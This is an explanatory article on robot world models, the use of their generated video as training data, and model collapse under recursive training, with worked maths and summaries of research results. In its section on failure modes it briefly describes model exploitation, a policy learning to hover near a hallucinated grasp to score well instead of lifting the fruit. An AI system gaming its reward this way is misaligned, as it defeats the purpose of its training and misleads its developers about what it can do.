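# Training on data from world models: can the results be trusted, and when do synthetic training loops collapse or drift?

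## What are world models, and how does their output become training data?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, given its present state and an action or instruction. In robotics, the prediction is usually a video. For example, given a camera image of a table and a command for the robot, the model generates video of the next few seconds. Robot developers train control software on such video, and some of it ends up in the training data of later world models. Learned models make mistakes, so any system trained on their output may learn those mistakes, and a model trained on its own output may add to them with each round. How much harm this does depends largely on what is trained on the data.

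The idea of a world model is much older than today's video generators. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) traces it to control theory and to the cognitive science of the 1960s, which proposed that internal models underlie mental simulation and planning. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) credits David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained controllers inside a compact learned environment, with popularizing the present name. Training on a world model's output is therefore about as old as the modern use of the term, but the output is now realistic enough for developers to treat it as footage.

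### A robot arm and a bowl of fruit

Take a robot arm that has to lift a peach out of a bowl. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, write a world model as a rule for sampling the next state:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ (the open gripper above the bowl), $a_t$ is the action (lower the hand, close the fingers), and $p$ is a probability distribution over what happens next. A distribution is needed because the same squeeze sometimes lifts the peach and sometimes lets it slip, and a faithful model generates both outcomes about as often as they occur. Rare cases such as the slip form the tail of the distribution. Some world models predict the state as a compressed code or the positions of objects rather than as an image, though most recent robot work uses video.

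The action can be a sentence, such as "pick up the peach", which doesn't specify the motion. An action-conditioned world model instead takes low-level robot commands. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) describes a simulator of this type for two-armed robots. Each command has fourteen numbers, seven for each arm: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. The software draws the commanded pose into the camera view as a circle with coloured lines, and the circle is larger when the hand is nearer the camera. The model then generates video to match.

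Hou and colleagues require a world model in robotics to predict how the future changes under the robot's actions. If the command closes the gripper two centimetres to the left of a peach, for example, the model should predict that the peach stays in the bowl. An ordinary video generator does not meet this definition just by producing a convincing clip of a robot picking fruit.

A policy is the model that chooses the robot's actions, mapping the camera image, and often an instruction, to a short run of commands. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build these on a pretrained vision-language model so that the policy starts with some knowledge of what a peach is before it is trained on any robot data. An inverse dynamics model infers which commands led from one frame to a later one, such as from an open gripper to the peach in the air. *Cosmos 3* (2026),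 NVIDIA's report on its current family of world models, shows how closely related these jobs are. During training, the developers add noise to some parts of a recording and leave others clean. When the video is noisy and the actions are clean, the network learns to predict the consequences of the actions. When the actions are noisy and the video is clean, it learns inverse dynamics. When both are noisy, it learns to act as a policy.

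A rollout is a sequence of states produced step by step, either by the physical robot arm (a real rollout) or by a world model (a generated rollout). World models typically generate rollouts in chunks. The model produces about a second of video, then uses some of those frames as context for the next chunk.

To learn pick-and-place tasks, a robot needs action signals as well as images, as NVIDIA points out, and generated video provides only the images. An inverse dynamics model can label a generated video with the commands that would have produced it. The labelled video, called a neural trajectory, can then serve as a demonstration in place of a recorded one, as it does in the DreamGen pipeline. Real video of people also lacks motor commands. Gao and colleagues therefore train one network to compress the difference between two consecutive frames into a short code, and a second to rebuild the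 later frame from that code and the earlier frame. The code is too small to hold much beyond the motion, so it can stand in for the missing action.

The term "world model" covers rather different systems in 2026. Cosmos 3 handles language, images, video, sound and actions in one architecture, and NVIDIA lists a text-driven world model, an action-conditioned world model and a robot policy among its uses. DreamDojo learns from first-person video of people, then adapts to a particular robot. GE-Sim 2.0 adds to its video generator one module that estimates the robot's joint angles and another that scores whether the task succeeded.

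### Why robotics wants generated data

People usually record demonstrations by teleoperation, steering the robot through the task, so each recording takes up an operator and a robot. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* quotes Jim Fan of NVIDIA, who names time, wear, safety and resets as the bottlenecks. In the fruit example, a reset means someone puts the peach back in the bowl.

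The resulting datasets are small and narrow compared with video datasets. Gao and colleagues report that DROID, a widely used collection of real robot recordings, holds 350 hours from 564 scenes, while AgiBot-World holds about 2,900 hours and a million trajectories from only 106 scenes. Their own collection of human video exceeds 44,000 hours. Robot datasets also consist mostly of expert demonstrations, so they contain few fumbled grasps, and a policy trained without examples of a peach slipping has little data for learning how to recover. A world model could provide more scenes, more kinds of fruit and more failures without more hours on the robot.

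Robots could already learn from artificial experience generated by physics engines, programs in which engineers write down the laws of motion and the properties of each object. These engines work well for rigid blocks but poorly for much of what a kitchen contains. *WorldComposer* (2026) describes a simulation platform for robot learning that needs separate numerical methods for garments, soft foods and fluids. *A Perspective on Open Challenges in Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) reports that physics-based models of deformation are highly accurate but need a lot of computation and precise material properties. To simulate the peach, someone would have to measure how it gives under pressure. According to *GE-Sim 2.0*, existing simulators also have trouble with contact and with the robot's own actuation, such as the slight flexing of its gears. A world model learns from footage of these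 things instead, so it needs no equations for them.

That advantage comes with errors that are harder to find, which is why it helps to separate generated data, which comes from a learned model, from simulation data, which comes from a hand-built physics engine. An engine's errors are simplifications that its designers chose and can look up. A world model's errors depend on what its training footage contained, and they can be invisible in the picture. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) argues that current world models often produce visually coherent predictions that fail under intervention. In one of its test scenes, a robot arm repeats the same push against a freestanding wall while the height of contact or the friction of the floor varies. A model that has learned only what pushing usually looks like has no basis for predicting different outcomes. An engine also lets researchers restore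 an identical state and try a different action from it. Simulation data cannot degrade a physics engine, because the engine does not retrain on its own output.

The word "synthetic" is used for both simulator output and video generated by a learned model. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports that the system trained on 400 million "real and synthetic videos". At least some of the synthetic videos come from simulation, since *Cosmos 3* describes one of its synthetic datasets as scenes of physically simulated objects colliding. A clip can also combine the two sources. In what NVIDIA calls video transfer, a learned model turns a depth map or an outline video into realistic footage. If the outlines come from a simulator, the simulator determines the motion and the learned model generates the surfaces, so errors in the motion and errors in the surfaces can have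 different causes.

### Four routes from world model to training set

In the shortest route, developers use the world model only once. They fit it to real footage, generate a batch of peach-picking videos with it, label the videos with actions, and train the policy on them, alone or together with real demonstrations.

A policy can also be trained inside a world model whose parameters stay fixed. The policy receives a generated image of the bowl, issues a few commands, receives the generated result, and continues until the episode ends. A scoring model checks whether the peach left the bowl, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the commands that scored well. The extra modules of GE-Sim 2.0 make this loop possible by providing the arm's joint angles, which the policy needs as well as the image, and the score, which the algorithm needs. Unlike in the single pass, the policy's commands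 now affect which situations the world model has to generate, including ones far from anything in its training footage.

In joint retraining, the improved policy runs on the physical arm, cameras record its successes and failures, and developers update the world model on those recordings before the policy trains in it again. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of World-VLA-Loop, which updates a video world model and a VLA in the same cycle, with each providing training signal for the other.

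Finally, generated video can enter the training data of a later world model. Sometimes developers do this on purpose. *Cosmos 3* reports that an earlier Cosmos model augmented clips from a driving simulator, which then helped train the part of Cosmos 3 that interprets scenes, though not the part that generates them. It can also happen unintentionally. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) argues that AI-generated images, which are now hard to tell from real ones, inevitably end up in the training sets of the next models. One developer's generated data can also end up training another developer's model. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies the case where several models learn from one another's data.

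### Collapse needs a return path

Of these routes only some can lead to model collapse in the strict sense. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines collapse as the degradation of generative models as more and more AI-generated data goes, over time, into training the next generation of them. The loop back to a generator is part of the definition. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) sets the loop out in symbols. A real dataset $D_0$ yields the first fitted model, with parameters $\hat\theta_1$. Samples from that model form the dataset $D_1$, which yields $\hat\theta_2$, and in general

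$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(D_t),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the fitting procedure and, after the first step, $D_t$ contains only samples from the model before. For the count to advance, somebody has to fit a new generator to the old generator's samples.

In a single pass, developers fit a policy to $D_1$ rather than another world model. An ordinary policy outputs arm commands, not video, so the chain ends at $\hat\theta_1$. The policy may still perform worse, because it can't practice recovering from a slipping peach if the world model never shows one. But a second batch from the same world model would have the same gap. The gap also doesn't grow when a policy practices inside a fixed world model, even over many thousands of updates, because $\hat\theta_1$ does not change.

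Joint retraining feeds data back into the world model, and the effect depends on which data developers include. If they use only recordings from the physical arm, the footage is real, but the policy's actions determine what it shows. If the arm always reaches from the left, the next world model gets little evidence about reaching from the right. If developers also include generated rollouts, the update meets the strict condition for collapse. Re-entry meets the same condition whenever the generated video trains the later model's generator. Collapse is then possible but not certain, and the proportion of real data that stays in the training set strongly affects whether it happens.

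A world-action model can be both the generator and the model being trained. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* uses the term for a model that starts from a pretrained video or world model and learns to predict both future states and robot actions. If developers fine-tune such a policy on video it generated, and the update changes the weights that generate video, they have also retrained the generator. What looked like a single pass is then the first iteration of a training loop. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* explicitly counts repeated fine-tuning of a pretrained model on generated data as this kind of recursive training.

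### Three different failures

Rollout drift is the growth of error within one generated sequence. Each chunk of video builds on frames the model has already generated, so if a peach comes out slightly too small in one chunk, the next chunk starts from that error.

Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well inside a world model by using the model's errors. For example, a world model might generate a peach that sticks to a robot's gripper whenever the fingers come near it, an error called a hallucinated grasp. A policy rewarded for lifting fruit can then learn to hover near the peach instead of gripping it.

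Generational drift is the movement of a model away from real data over successive rounds of retraining. After several rounds, slips may vanish from the generated videos even though each clip looks sharp. Drift is called model collapse when earlier models' output causes the degradation, though authors differ on how much degradation counts as collapse.

The three failures arise at different stages. Rollout drift can spoil the first video that a new world model generates, before any policy has trained on it. Exploitation requires a policy that is being optimised, but the world model can stay fixed. Generational drift requires the world model itself to be retrained repeatedly. A remedy for one failure may therefore do nothing for another. Shorter rollouts leave less time for the peach to shrink, for example, but they do not restore slips that have dropped out of the training data. One failure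 can also contribute to another. In their survey of embodied intelligence, Wang and colleagues describe a chain in which a model learns its own artefacts from synthetic data, a scoring model rewards them, and a policy then learns to seek them out.

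## What is model collapse, and why does it happen?

The term "model collapse" dates from May 2023, when Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023), in *The Curse of Recursion*, asked what would happen to language models once earlier models had written much of the text on the web. They first called the effect "model dementia" but changed the name after readers objected that it trivialised an illness. A post about the work on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares it to training a model on Mozart and getting something like Mozart without the sparkle, which the post calls Salieri. The worry is what the fifth or sixth generation would sound like if each model trained on the output of the one before.

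*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), a revised version published in *Nature* in July 2024, describes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, the model starts losing information about the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. In the fruit bowl example, early collapse would produce videos that are still sharp but no longer show slips. In late collapse, nearly every generated grasp would be the same, and a real arm might never make it.

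### Nine generations of a language model

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34.

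They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block with 64 more, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, used that model to generate another dataset, and continued to a ninth generation. They did five runs with different random seeds.

In one version, no real text remained after the first generation. Shumailov and colleagues give the resulting loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which makes sense only as an increase over the original 34, because their chart's scale runs from 35 to 60. In the other version, every generation's training data included a random 10% of the real text, and the degradation was minor. That version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real text was not the only difference between the two. Even the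 worst models stayed well below a perplexity of 115, which means they had still learned part of the task from generated text.

The generated text changed in two opposite ways that the averages don't show. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also a growing amount that the first model would almost never produce. So the later models lost rare material from the real articles and added errors of their own. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Such repetition is a common fault of text generators, so the researchers tried penalising it. Perplexity doubled, which suggests that repetition was not the cause of the decline.

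This is fairly modest evidence for the blog post's claim that text becomes garbage within a few generations, which fits the jackrabbit example better than the average result. The model was small, and every generation started from the same pretrained network, which limited how far it could move. Shumailov and colleagues themselves reported only early signs of collapse under fine-tuning. The experiment also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so favoured common text from the start.

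Models trained from scratch degraded further. In one run, the researchers fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a blend of bell curves, to two clusters of points, drawing a thousand new points for each generation. By generation 50 the fitted shape already misrepresented the clusters, and by generation 2,000 it had shrunk almost to a single point. The researchers also trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it, on handwritten digits. By generation 20, the generated images looked like a mixture of all the digits. Neither chain received any real data after the first generation.

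### Three sources of error

The *Nature* article attributes collapse to three sources of error, and the preprint listed only the first two. The main one is finite sampling. Any batch of generated grasps is limited in size, so by chance it will leave out some of what the model could have produced, and the next model is trained without the missing part.

Limited expressiveness means that the model cannot represent the data even with unlimited samples. A single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters, for example, puts a lot of probability in the empty space between them. A world model with this problem might blend "the peach is in the gripper" and "the peach is in the bowl" into a peach that hangs halfway between the two. On its own, this error occurs only in the first fit, because after that the data come from a distribution that the model can represent exactly.

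The third source of error is imperfect training. The usual learning algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, and the choice of what to optimise both bias training towards some solutions over others. These biases would remain even with infinite data and a fully expressive network.

The errors can offset each other or add up. A more expressive network may capture the real distribution better, but it may also fit the noise in its training sample more closely. But finite sampling alone can cause collapse, and two short calculations show how.

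### A bell curve that narrows

Take one number that describes a grasp, such as the height at which the fingers close, and suppose it follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Draw $M$ samples $x_1, \dots, x_M$, fit a new bell curve to them, draw $M$ samples from that curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood fit, which chooses the curve that makes the observed samples most probable, uses the sample mean $\bar{x}$ and the average squared distance from it. The trouble is that $\bar{x}$ always sits closer to the samples than the true mean does:

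$$\sum_j (x_j - \mu)^2 = \sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2 + M(\bar{x} - \mu)^2$$

On average the left side equals $M\sigma^2$ and the last term equals $\sigma^2$. The remaining sum therefore averages $(M-1)\sigma^2$, and dividing by $M$ gives the expected variance of the new fit:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)\sigma^2$$

Each generation loses the same fraction, so after $n$ generations the expected variance is $(1 - 1/M)^n$ of the original. After 100 generations, about 37% is left if $M = 100$, and about 99% if $M = 10{,}000$.

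Each refit also moves the mean by a small random amount. The expected squared distance between the mean and its starting value grows by exactly as much as the expected variance shrinks. If many laboratories ran this loop separately, each would end up with grasps at nearly one height, but that height would vary between laboratories about as much as the original grasps did.

Many statisticians divide by $M - 1$ instead of $M$, which makes the estimate unbiased, so the expected variance no longer shrinks. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the loop still collapses. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a long product of such factors tends towards zero. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%. With $M = 100$, a typical loop keeps only about 36% of its variance after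 100 generations, while a few loops with very large variances hold the average at 100%. The maximum-likelihood fit, which divides by $M$, also shrinks the expected variance, so a typical loop keeps only about 13%.

For either estimator and $M \geq 3$, Suresh and colleagues bound the chance that the standard deviation $\sigma_n$ still exceeds some small value $\epsilon$ after $n$ generations:

$$\Pr(\sigma_n > \epsilon) \le \frac{\sigma_0}{\epsilon}\exp\left(-\frac{n}{4M-1}\right)$$

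The number of generations needed for collapse thus grows roughly in proportion to $M$, so collapse takes about ten times as many generations with a batch ten times as large. Since real training sets are very large, the authors conclude that this kind of collapse could be very slow, at least for models close to optimal. They also call the distributions they study almost toy-like.

All of this assumes that each generation trains only on samples from the one before. The *Nature* article describes a more general recipe that mixes the new model's samples with the previous generation's data and the original data, but its theory sets the shares of the last two to zero. The printed text named the wrong pair of shares, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed the error. Keeping the original data in the mix can change the outcome considerably.

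### How slipped grasps disappear

Variance is a poor guide to rare events, because a bell curve has no separate category for a slip. Counts are more useful here. Suppose a world model generates a slip with probability 0.001, and developers sample 1,000 grasps from it. The probability that the batch contains no slip is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If the training sample contains no slips, a model fitted only to the observed frequencies gives them a probability of zero. It generates none, so the next model's training data contains none, and slips never come back. If the sample contains two slips when one was expected, the rate doubles, and the next generation starts from the doubled rate. The rate moves up and down by chance until it reaches 0 or 1, where it stays.

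Shumailov and colleagues show that such a loop must end with every sample identical, and that the chance of ending on a given outcome equals that outcome's original probability. In this example, 999 out of 1,000 loops would end with no slips, and the remaining loop would end with only slips.

How long this takes depends on how often the event occurred in the original dataset. Suresh and colleagues showed that if it occurred $\lambda$ times, the chance that it has vanished by generation $k$ is at most $e^{-\lambda g_k}$, where $g_1 = 1$ and $g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$. The formula matched their simulations. For 1,000 grasps per generation, it gives the following limits.

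| Slips in the original 1,000 grasps | Chance of loss by generation 1 | By generation 10 | By generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 14% |

Suresh and colleagues find this reassuring for language, where relatively frequent words and phrases would survive a very large number of rounds. It is less reassuring for robots, because their datasets are small and "slip" covers many different events. Ten slips among 1,000 grasps might each be of a different kind, such as a wet peach, a bruised peach or a bad angle. On average, about four of those ten kinds would be missing from the first generated batch, even if it still contained about ten slips in total. Developers who only counted slips wouldn't notice the loss.

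However, an event that disappears from the training data can still return, because neural networks do more than count examples. A video model that has seen thousands of objects fall may still give a slipping peach some probability, even if its latest training data contain no slips. But nothing in the new data keeps the frequency of slips correct, so the model may generate them too rarely or in the wrong way.

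### Why more generated data stops helping

Developers normally expect more data to help. In many fields, a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data, a relationship known as a scaling law. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) calculate how these laws change when the tail of the data distribution is missing.

They rank outcomes from most to least common and assume that the probability of outcome $i$ is proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern. Their simplest learner answers correctly for any outcome it has seen and fails on all others. After $T$ real samples, its error is roughly $T^{-(1-1/\beta)}$. The error keeps falling because new samples keep including rare outcomes that earlier samples lacked.

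Now suppose the samples come from a generator that produces only the $k$ most common outcomes. Tested on the real distribution, the learner has an error of roughly

$$E \approx T^{-(1-1/\beta)} + k^{-(\beta-1)}.$$

The second term does not depend on $T$, so more data stops helping much once $T$ reaches about $k^\beta$. Up to constant factors, with $\beta = 3/2$ and $k = 1{,}000$, this happens at about 32,000 samples, and the error stays near 3% however many more samples are generated.

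The cut-off can arise without anyone choosing it. If the generator itself learned from $T_0$ real samples, outcomes much rarer than one in $T_0$ were probably absent from its training set. This puts $k$ at about $T_0^{1/\beta}$, and the error becomes

$$E \approx T^{-c} + T_0^{-c}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

For this learner, a million hours of generated video cannot make up for a world model trained on only a few thousand real hours. This limit applies even with one generation. In a loop, each generation adds another $T_0^{-c}$ to the error, so after $n$ generations the error is roughly $T^{-c} + nT_0^{-c}$.

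Developers can also remove the tail of rare outputs through the settings they use to generate data. They often set language models to discard the least likely next words, or to run at a low "temperature", which concentrates probability on the likely ones. Image generators have similar controls, such as guidance in diffusion models, the type behind most current video generators. Guidance pushes each sample towards a closer match with the prompt. If the prompt is "pick up the peach", a setting that makes the clips look cleaner may also remove fumbled attempts.

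To test the theory on a larger model, Dohmatob and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. The model generated the last 32 tokens of each passage from the first 96, and the next model trained only on those 32. The first generated dataset was still useful, though less so than the real text, and the second was much less useful. In a separate test, they trained networks to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Networks trained on real examples learned new divisors in bursts, while those trained only on generated examples failed to learn some of them.

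These experiments support the general prediction, but the size of the plateau may not carry over to robots. The learner in the theory cannot generalise at all, whereas a robot policy that has recovered from a slipping peach is probably more likely to recover from a slipping plum. The Llama 2 runs also used both of the decoding settings that thin the tail, so they don't separate the effects of those settings from those of finite data.

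### Mode collapse, overfitting and forgetting

Model collapse takes its name from mode collapse, a fault of generative adversarial networks. In these networks, a generator produces samples and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Mode collapse occurs when the generator settles on a few outputs that fool the discriminator and produces little else. The result can resemble late model collapse, but it arises within one training run and can occur even when all the training data is real. If a world model trained only once, on real footage, shows the same grasp in every video, recursive training cannot be the reason.

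Overfitting can also occur in a single run. An overfitted model has learned accidental details of its training samples, so it does well on those samples and worse on new ones from the same source. Overfitting can make collapse worse, because the next generation learns those details as if they were real patterns. But even a small model can collapse, as the bell curve above does with only two parameters. The usual check for overfitting, which compares performance on training data with performance on held-out data, can miss collapse if the held-out data are generated too. For example, a tenth-generation world model could predict the ninth generation's videos very well but still be wrong about how the real robot behaves.

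Researchers disagree on whether collapse is a kind of forgetting. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new tasks. In their account, a chain of models comes to misinterpret its own output as reality. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting broadly enough to include any change in a model's predictions from training on its own output. This makes degradation inevitable by definition, and the paper calls the explanation tautological. Unlike the calculations for bell curves and rare events, the explanation doesn't show how fast a loop degrades or what it loses first.

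Some theoretical evidence also suggests that degradation is not universal. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* studies chains of simplified neural networks, each trained on data from the previous one, and predicts that the chain can settle on a stable, structured dataset. The paper contrasts this with model collapse but notes that the theory still has to be extended to nonlinear networks, which include all current world models. A stable dataset might also be incomplete, for example if it preserved regular grasps from generation to generation but contained no slips.

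## When does training on a mix of real and generated data stay stable?

The narrowing bell curve and the vanishing slips both come from loops in which developers discard all earlier data at every generation. Few robotics teams would do this on purpose, since a real recording takes an operator's time to make and costs very little to store. When the real data are kept, the error stops growing in some mathematical models, and it can fall to zero if new real data keep arriving. Other results seem to show that a tiny amount of generated data is enough to cause collapse, but most of this disagreement comes from research groups measuring different things.

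### Replacing, accumulating and keeping to a budget

Suppose a team starts with 1,000 real grasps, and each generation of its world model produces 1,000 more. If the team replaces its data, every new model trains only on the latest 1,000 generated grasps. If the team accumulates data, the second model trains on 2,000 grasps and the tenth on 10,000, of which 1,000 are real. Training takes more compute with every generation. A team with limited compute could instead draw 1,000 grasps at random from the accumulated pool, so the tenth model would train on only about 100 real ones.

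*Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared these three workflows on multidimensional bell curves, on kernel density estimates (which put a small bump of probability at every data point) and on fine-tuned language models. Replacement led to collapse in all three settings. Under accumulation, the test loss did not diverge, even though the real share of the data shrank towards zero. With a fixed budget, the loss rose slowly. A team that keeps every recording but trains on a shrinking share of them can therefore still see its model get worse.

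A regression model shows why accumulation helps. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, assume that a linear rule connects $d$ input measurements to an outcome, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on top. For the fruit bowl, the inputs might be the height, angle and force of a grasp, and the outcome how far the peach moves. The first model learns the rule from $T$ real examples. It then predicts outcomes for the same $T$ inputs, adds fresh noise to them, and passes them on as training data. After $n$ fitted models, the expected squared error is

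$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

The fraction in front is the error of the first model, which trained on real data alone. Under replacement, each new model keeps the errors of all the earlier ones and adds an equally large error of its own. Under accumulation, batch $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fitted rule only $1/i$ as far and adds only $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The sum of these $1/i^2$ terms never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64.

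The larger training set explains only part of the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a loop that discards old data but generates a larger batch each time, matching the size of the accumulated pool. The terms in the sum then become $1/i$, so the error grows without limit, though slowly.

| Training data | Error after 10 generations (first model = 1) | After 100 | In the long run |
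|---|---|---|---|
| Latest generated batch, constant size | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| Latest generated batch, growing size | 2.93 | 5.19 | No limit |
| All real and generated data | 1.55 | 1.63 | Below 1.64 |

Even in the bottom row, the error starts at 1 and rises. Generated data never improves the model in this setting, so a team would get the lowest error by stopping after the first fit. The calculation also covers only the error that comes from noisy labels. Because the true rule and every fitted model are linear, it leaves out systematic mistakes, such as those a world model makes when it has never learned how a soft peach deforms.

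### Tests on text, molecules and faces

To see whether neural networks behave the same way, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. They used a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 125 million. Each trained model generated a new dataset as large as the original, which either replaced the existing data or was added to it. Test loss rose in every replacement run but stayed level or fell in every accumulation run, at both sampling temperatures tested. Replacement runs degraded faster at the lower temperature, which fits the earlier point that lowering the temperature makes rare outputs rarer. When the replacement dataset was allowed to grow to the same size as the accumulated one, the loss still rose, but more slowly, as the regression predicts.

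GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. The comparison is still valid, because the question is whether later models move away from the original dataset. But simple stories written by a language model may be easier for another language model to reproduce than kitchen footage is for a world model.

A diffusion model of molecular shapes, trained on 40,000 examples, gave a similar result over eight generations. Replacing earlier data with generated data raised the loss mostly in the first generation trained on generated data, while adding generated data to the earlier data kept the loss roughly constant.

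Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on CelebA, a dataset of 200,000 celebrity photographs. Under replacement, the models eventually generated essentially a single face. Accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Test error kept rising slowly, and although later models still varied major features such as gender, they seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories. This type of loss would matter in a robot dataset, where a slip is more like a small detail than a major feature. The paper also mentions an earlier experiment by another group, in which a different image model with a much smaller dataset degraded quickly even under accumulation. It doesn't explain the discrepancy.

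### How much real data is enough?

Accumulation lets the real share shrink. A team could instead hold the share constant by training every generation on all its original recordings plus a limited amount of video from the latest model. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, analyse this loop. They write $\lambda$ for the ratio of generated to real data, so $\lambda = 1$ means equal amounts. With unlimited samples, the loop returns to the best available model after a small disturbance if

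$$\lambda\left(1 + \frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) < \frac{1}{2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the real data and the best model the architecture can represent. The constant $\alpha$ measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at that best model, and $L$ measures how much the curvature of the log-likelihood can vary between data points. In words, the model has to be able to fit the real data well, its first version has to start close to that fit, and real data have to make up a large enough share of the training data.

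If the architecture can represent the data perfectly, then $\varepsilon = 0$ and the condition becomes $\lambda < 1/2$, or more than two real clips for every generated one. At $\lambda = 1/4$, each round of retraining reduces the error to at most a third of what it was. If $L\varepsilon/\alpha$ is 1 instead, the team needs more than four real clips for every generated one.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, when a loop estimates the mean of a bell curve, again with unlimited samples, each new estimate is a weighted average of the true mean and the previous estimate, so each round leaves a fraction $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the error. That fraction is below 1 for any finite $\lambda$, so the error shrinks even when generated data greatly outnumber real data. With limited samples, Bertrand and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the model stays within some distance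 of the best one with high probability. That distance depends on how much data each round uses.

They also fine-tuned diffusion models repeatedly on two image datasets. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images of objects and animals, one diffusion model stayed stable at every ratio up to equal amounts of real and generated data. On 70,000 photographs of faces, the same type of model was stable only below about $\lambda = 0.5$. At equal amounts, the statistics of the generated faces could drift from those of real faces, yet the paper's sample faces from an equal mix look about as good as those from a model retrained on real photographs. Someone checking a world model by watching its videos could miss the same kind of drift.

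All these loops reuse the original real data. A loop can instead discard all earlier data and add a few new real examples each round. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studies this for exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes the bell curve. These models collapse when trained only on their own samples. Adding a single outside example per round can prevent this, however many generated samples accompany it. In one simulation of ten two-valued variables, a model trained each round on 50 generated examples and one outside example had not collapsed after ten million rounds.

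The mean of a bell curve of fixed width $\sigma$ shows how little this kind of stability can be worth. If each generation trains on $M$ generated samples and $m$ new real ones, with $M$ much larger than $m$, the estimated mean ends up moving randomly around the true value with a variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2m}.$$

Averaging $2m$ real samples, without generating any data, would estimate the mean just as accurately. With one real grasp per round, the loop never collapses, but its estimate of the mean is never more accurate than the average of two real grasps.

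Jangjoo and colleagues find that regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values during training, can also prevent collapse, but not reliably. In a model of event counts, their regularised loop still collapsed until they added outside data. They also caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than their theory allows for. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) uses a geometric measure of the distance between models to argue that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

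### Why 0.1% generated data can count as collapse

By contrast, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that even one synthetic example per thousand can lead to collapse, meaning that ever larger training sets stop improving the model.

Their setting has no succession of models. A learner trains once on a mixture in which a share $p_2$ of the examples follows a slightly wrong rule, and the researchers let the total amount of data grow while $p_2$ stays fixed. In the simplest version, the inputs have the same distribution in both parts of the mixture. With unlimited data, the learner recovers a weighted average of the two rules. If the wrong rule's predictions differ from the right rule's by $c^2$ on average, after squaring, the learner's error approaches

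$$E_{\text{floor}} = p_2^2\, c^2.$$

More data cannot lower this floor as long as the mixture and the wrong rule stay the same. At one synthetic example per thousand, however, the floor is only a millionth of $c^2$. A learner with only real data has an error of about $\sigma^2 d/n$ after $n$ examples. If the noise $\sigma^2$ is as large as the gap $c^2$, that error falls to the level of the floor at about a million examples for each of the $d$ inputs. With 10% synthetic data, the floor is higher, and the error reaches it at about a hundred examples per input. The headline figure of 0.1% is correct in the limit, but most robot datasets would be far too small for the floor to be visible, so a large share of poor video is a more realistic concern.

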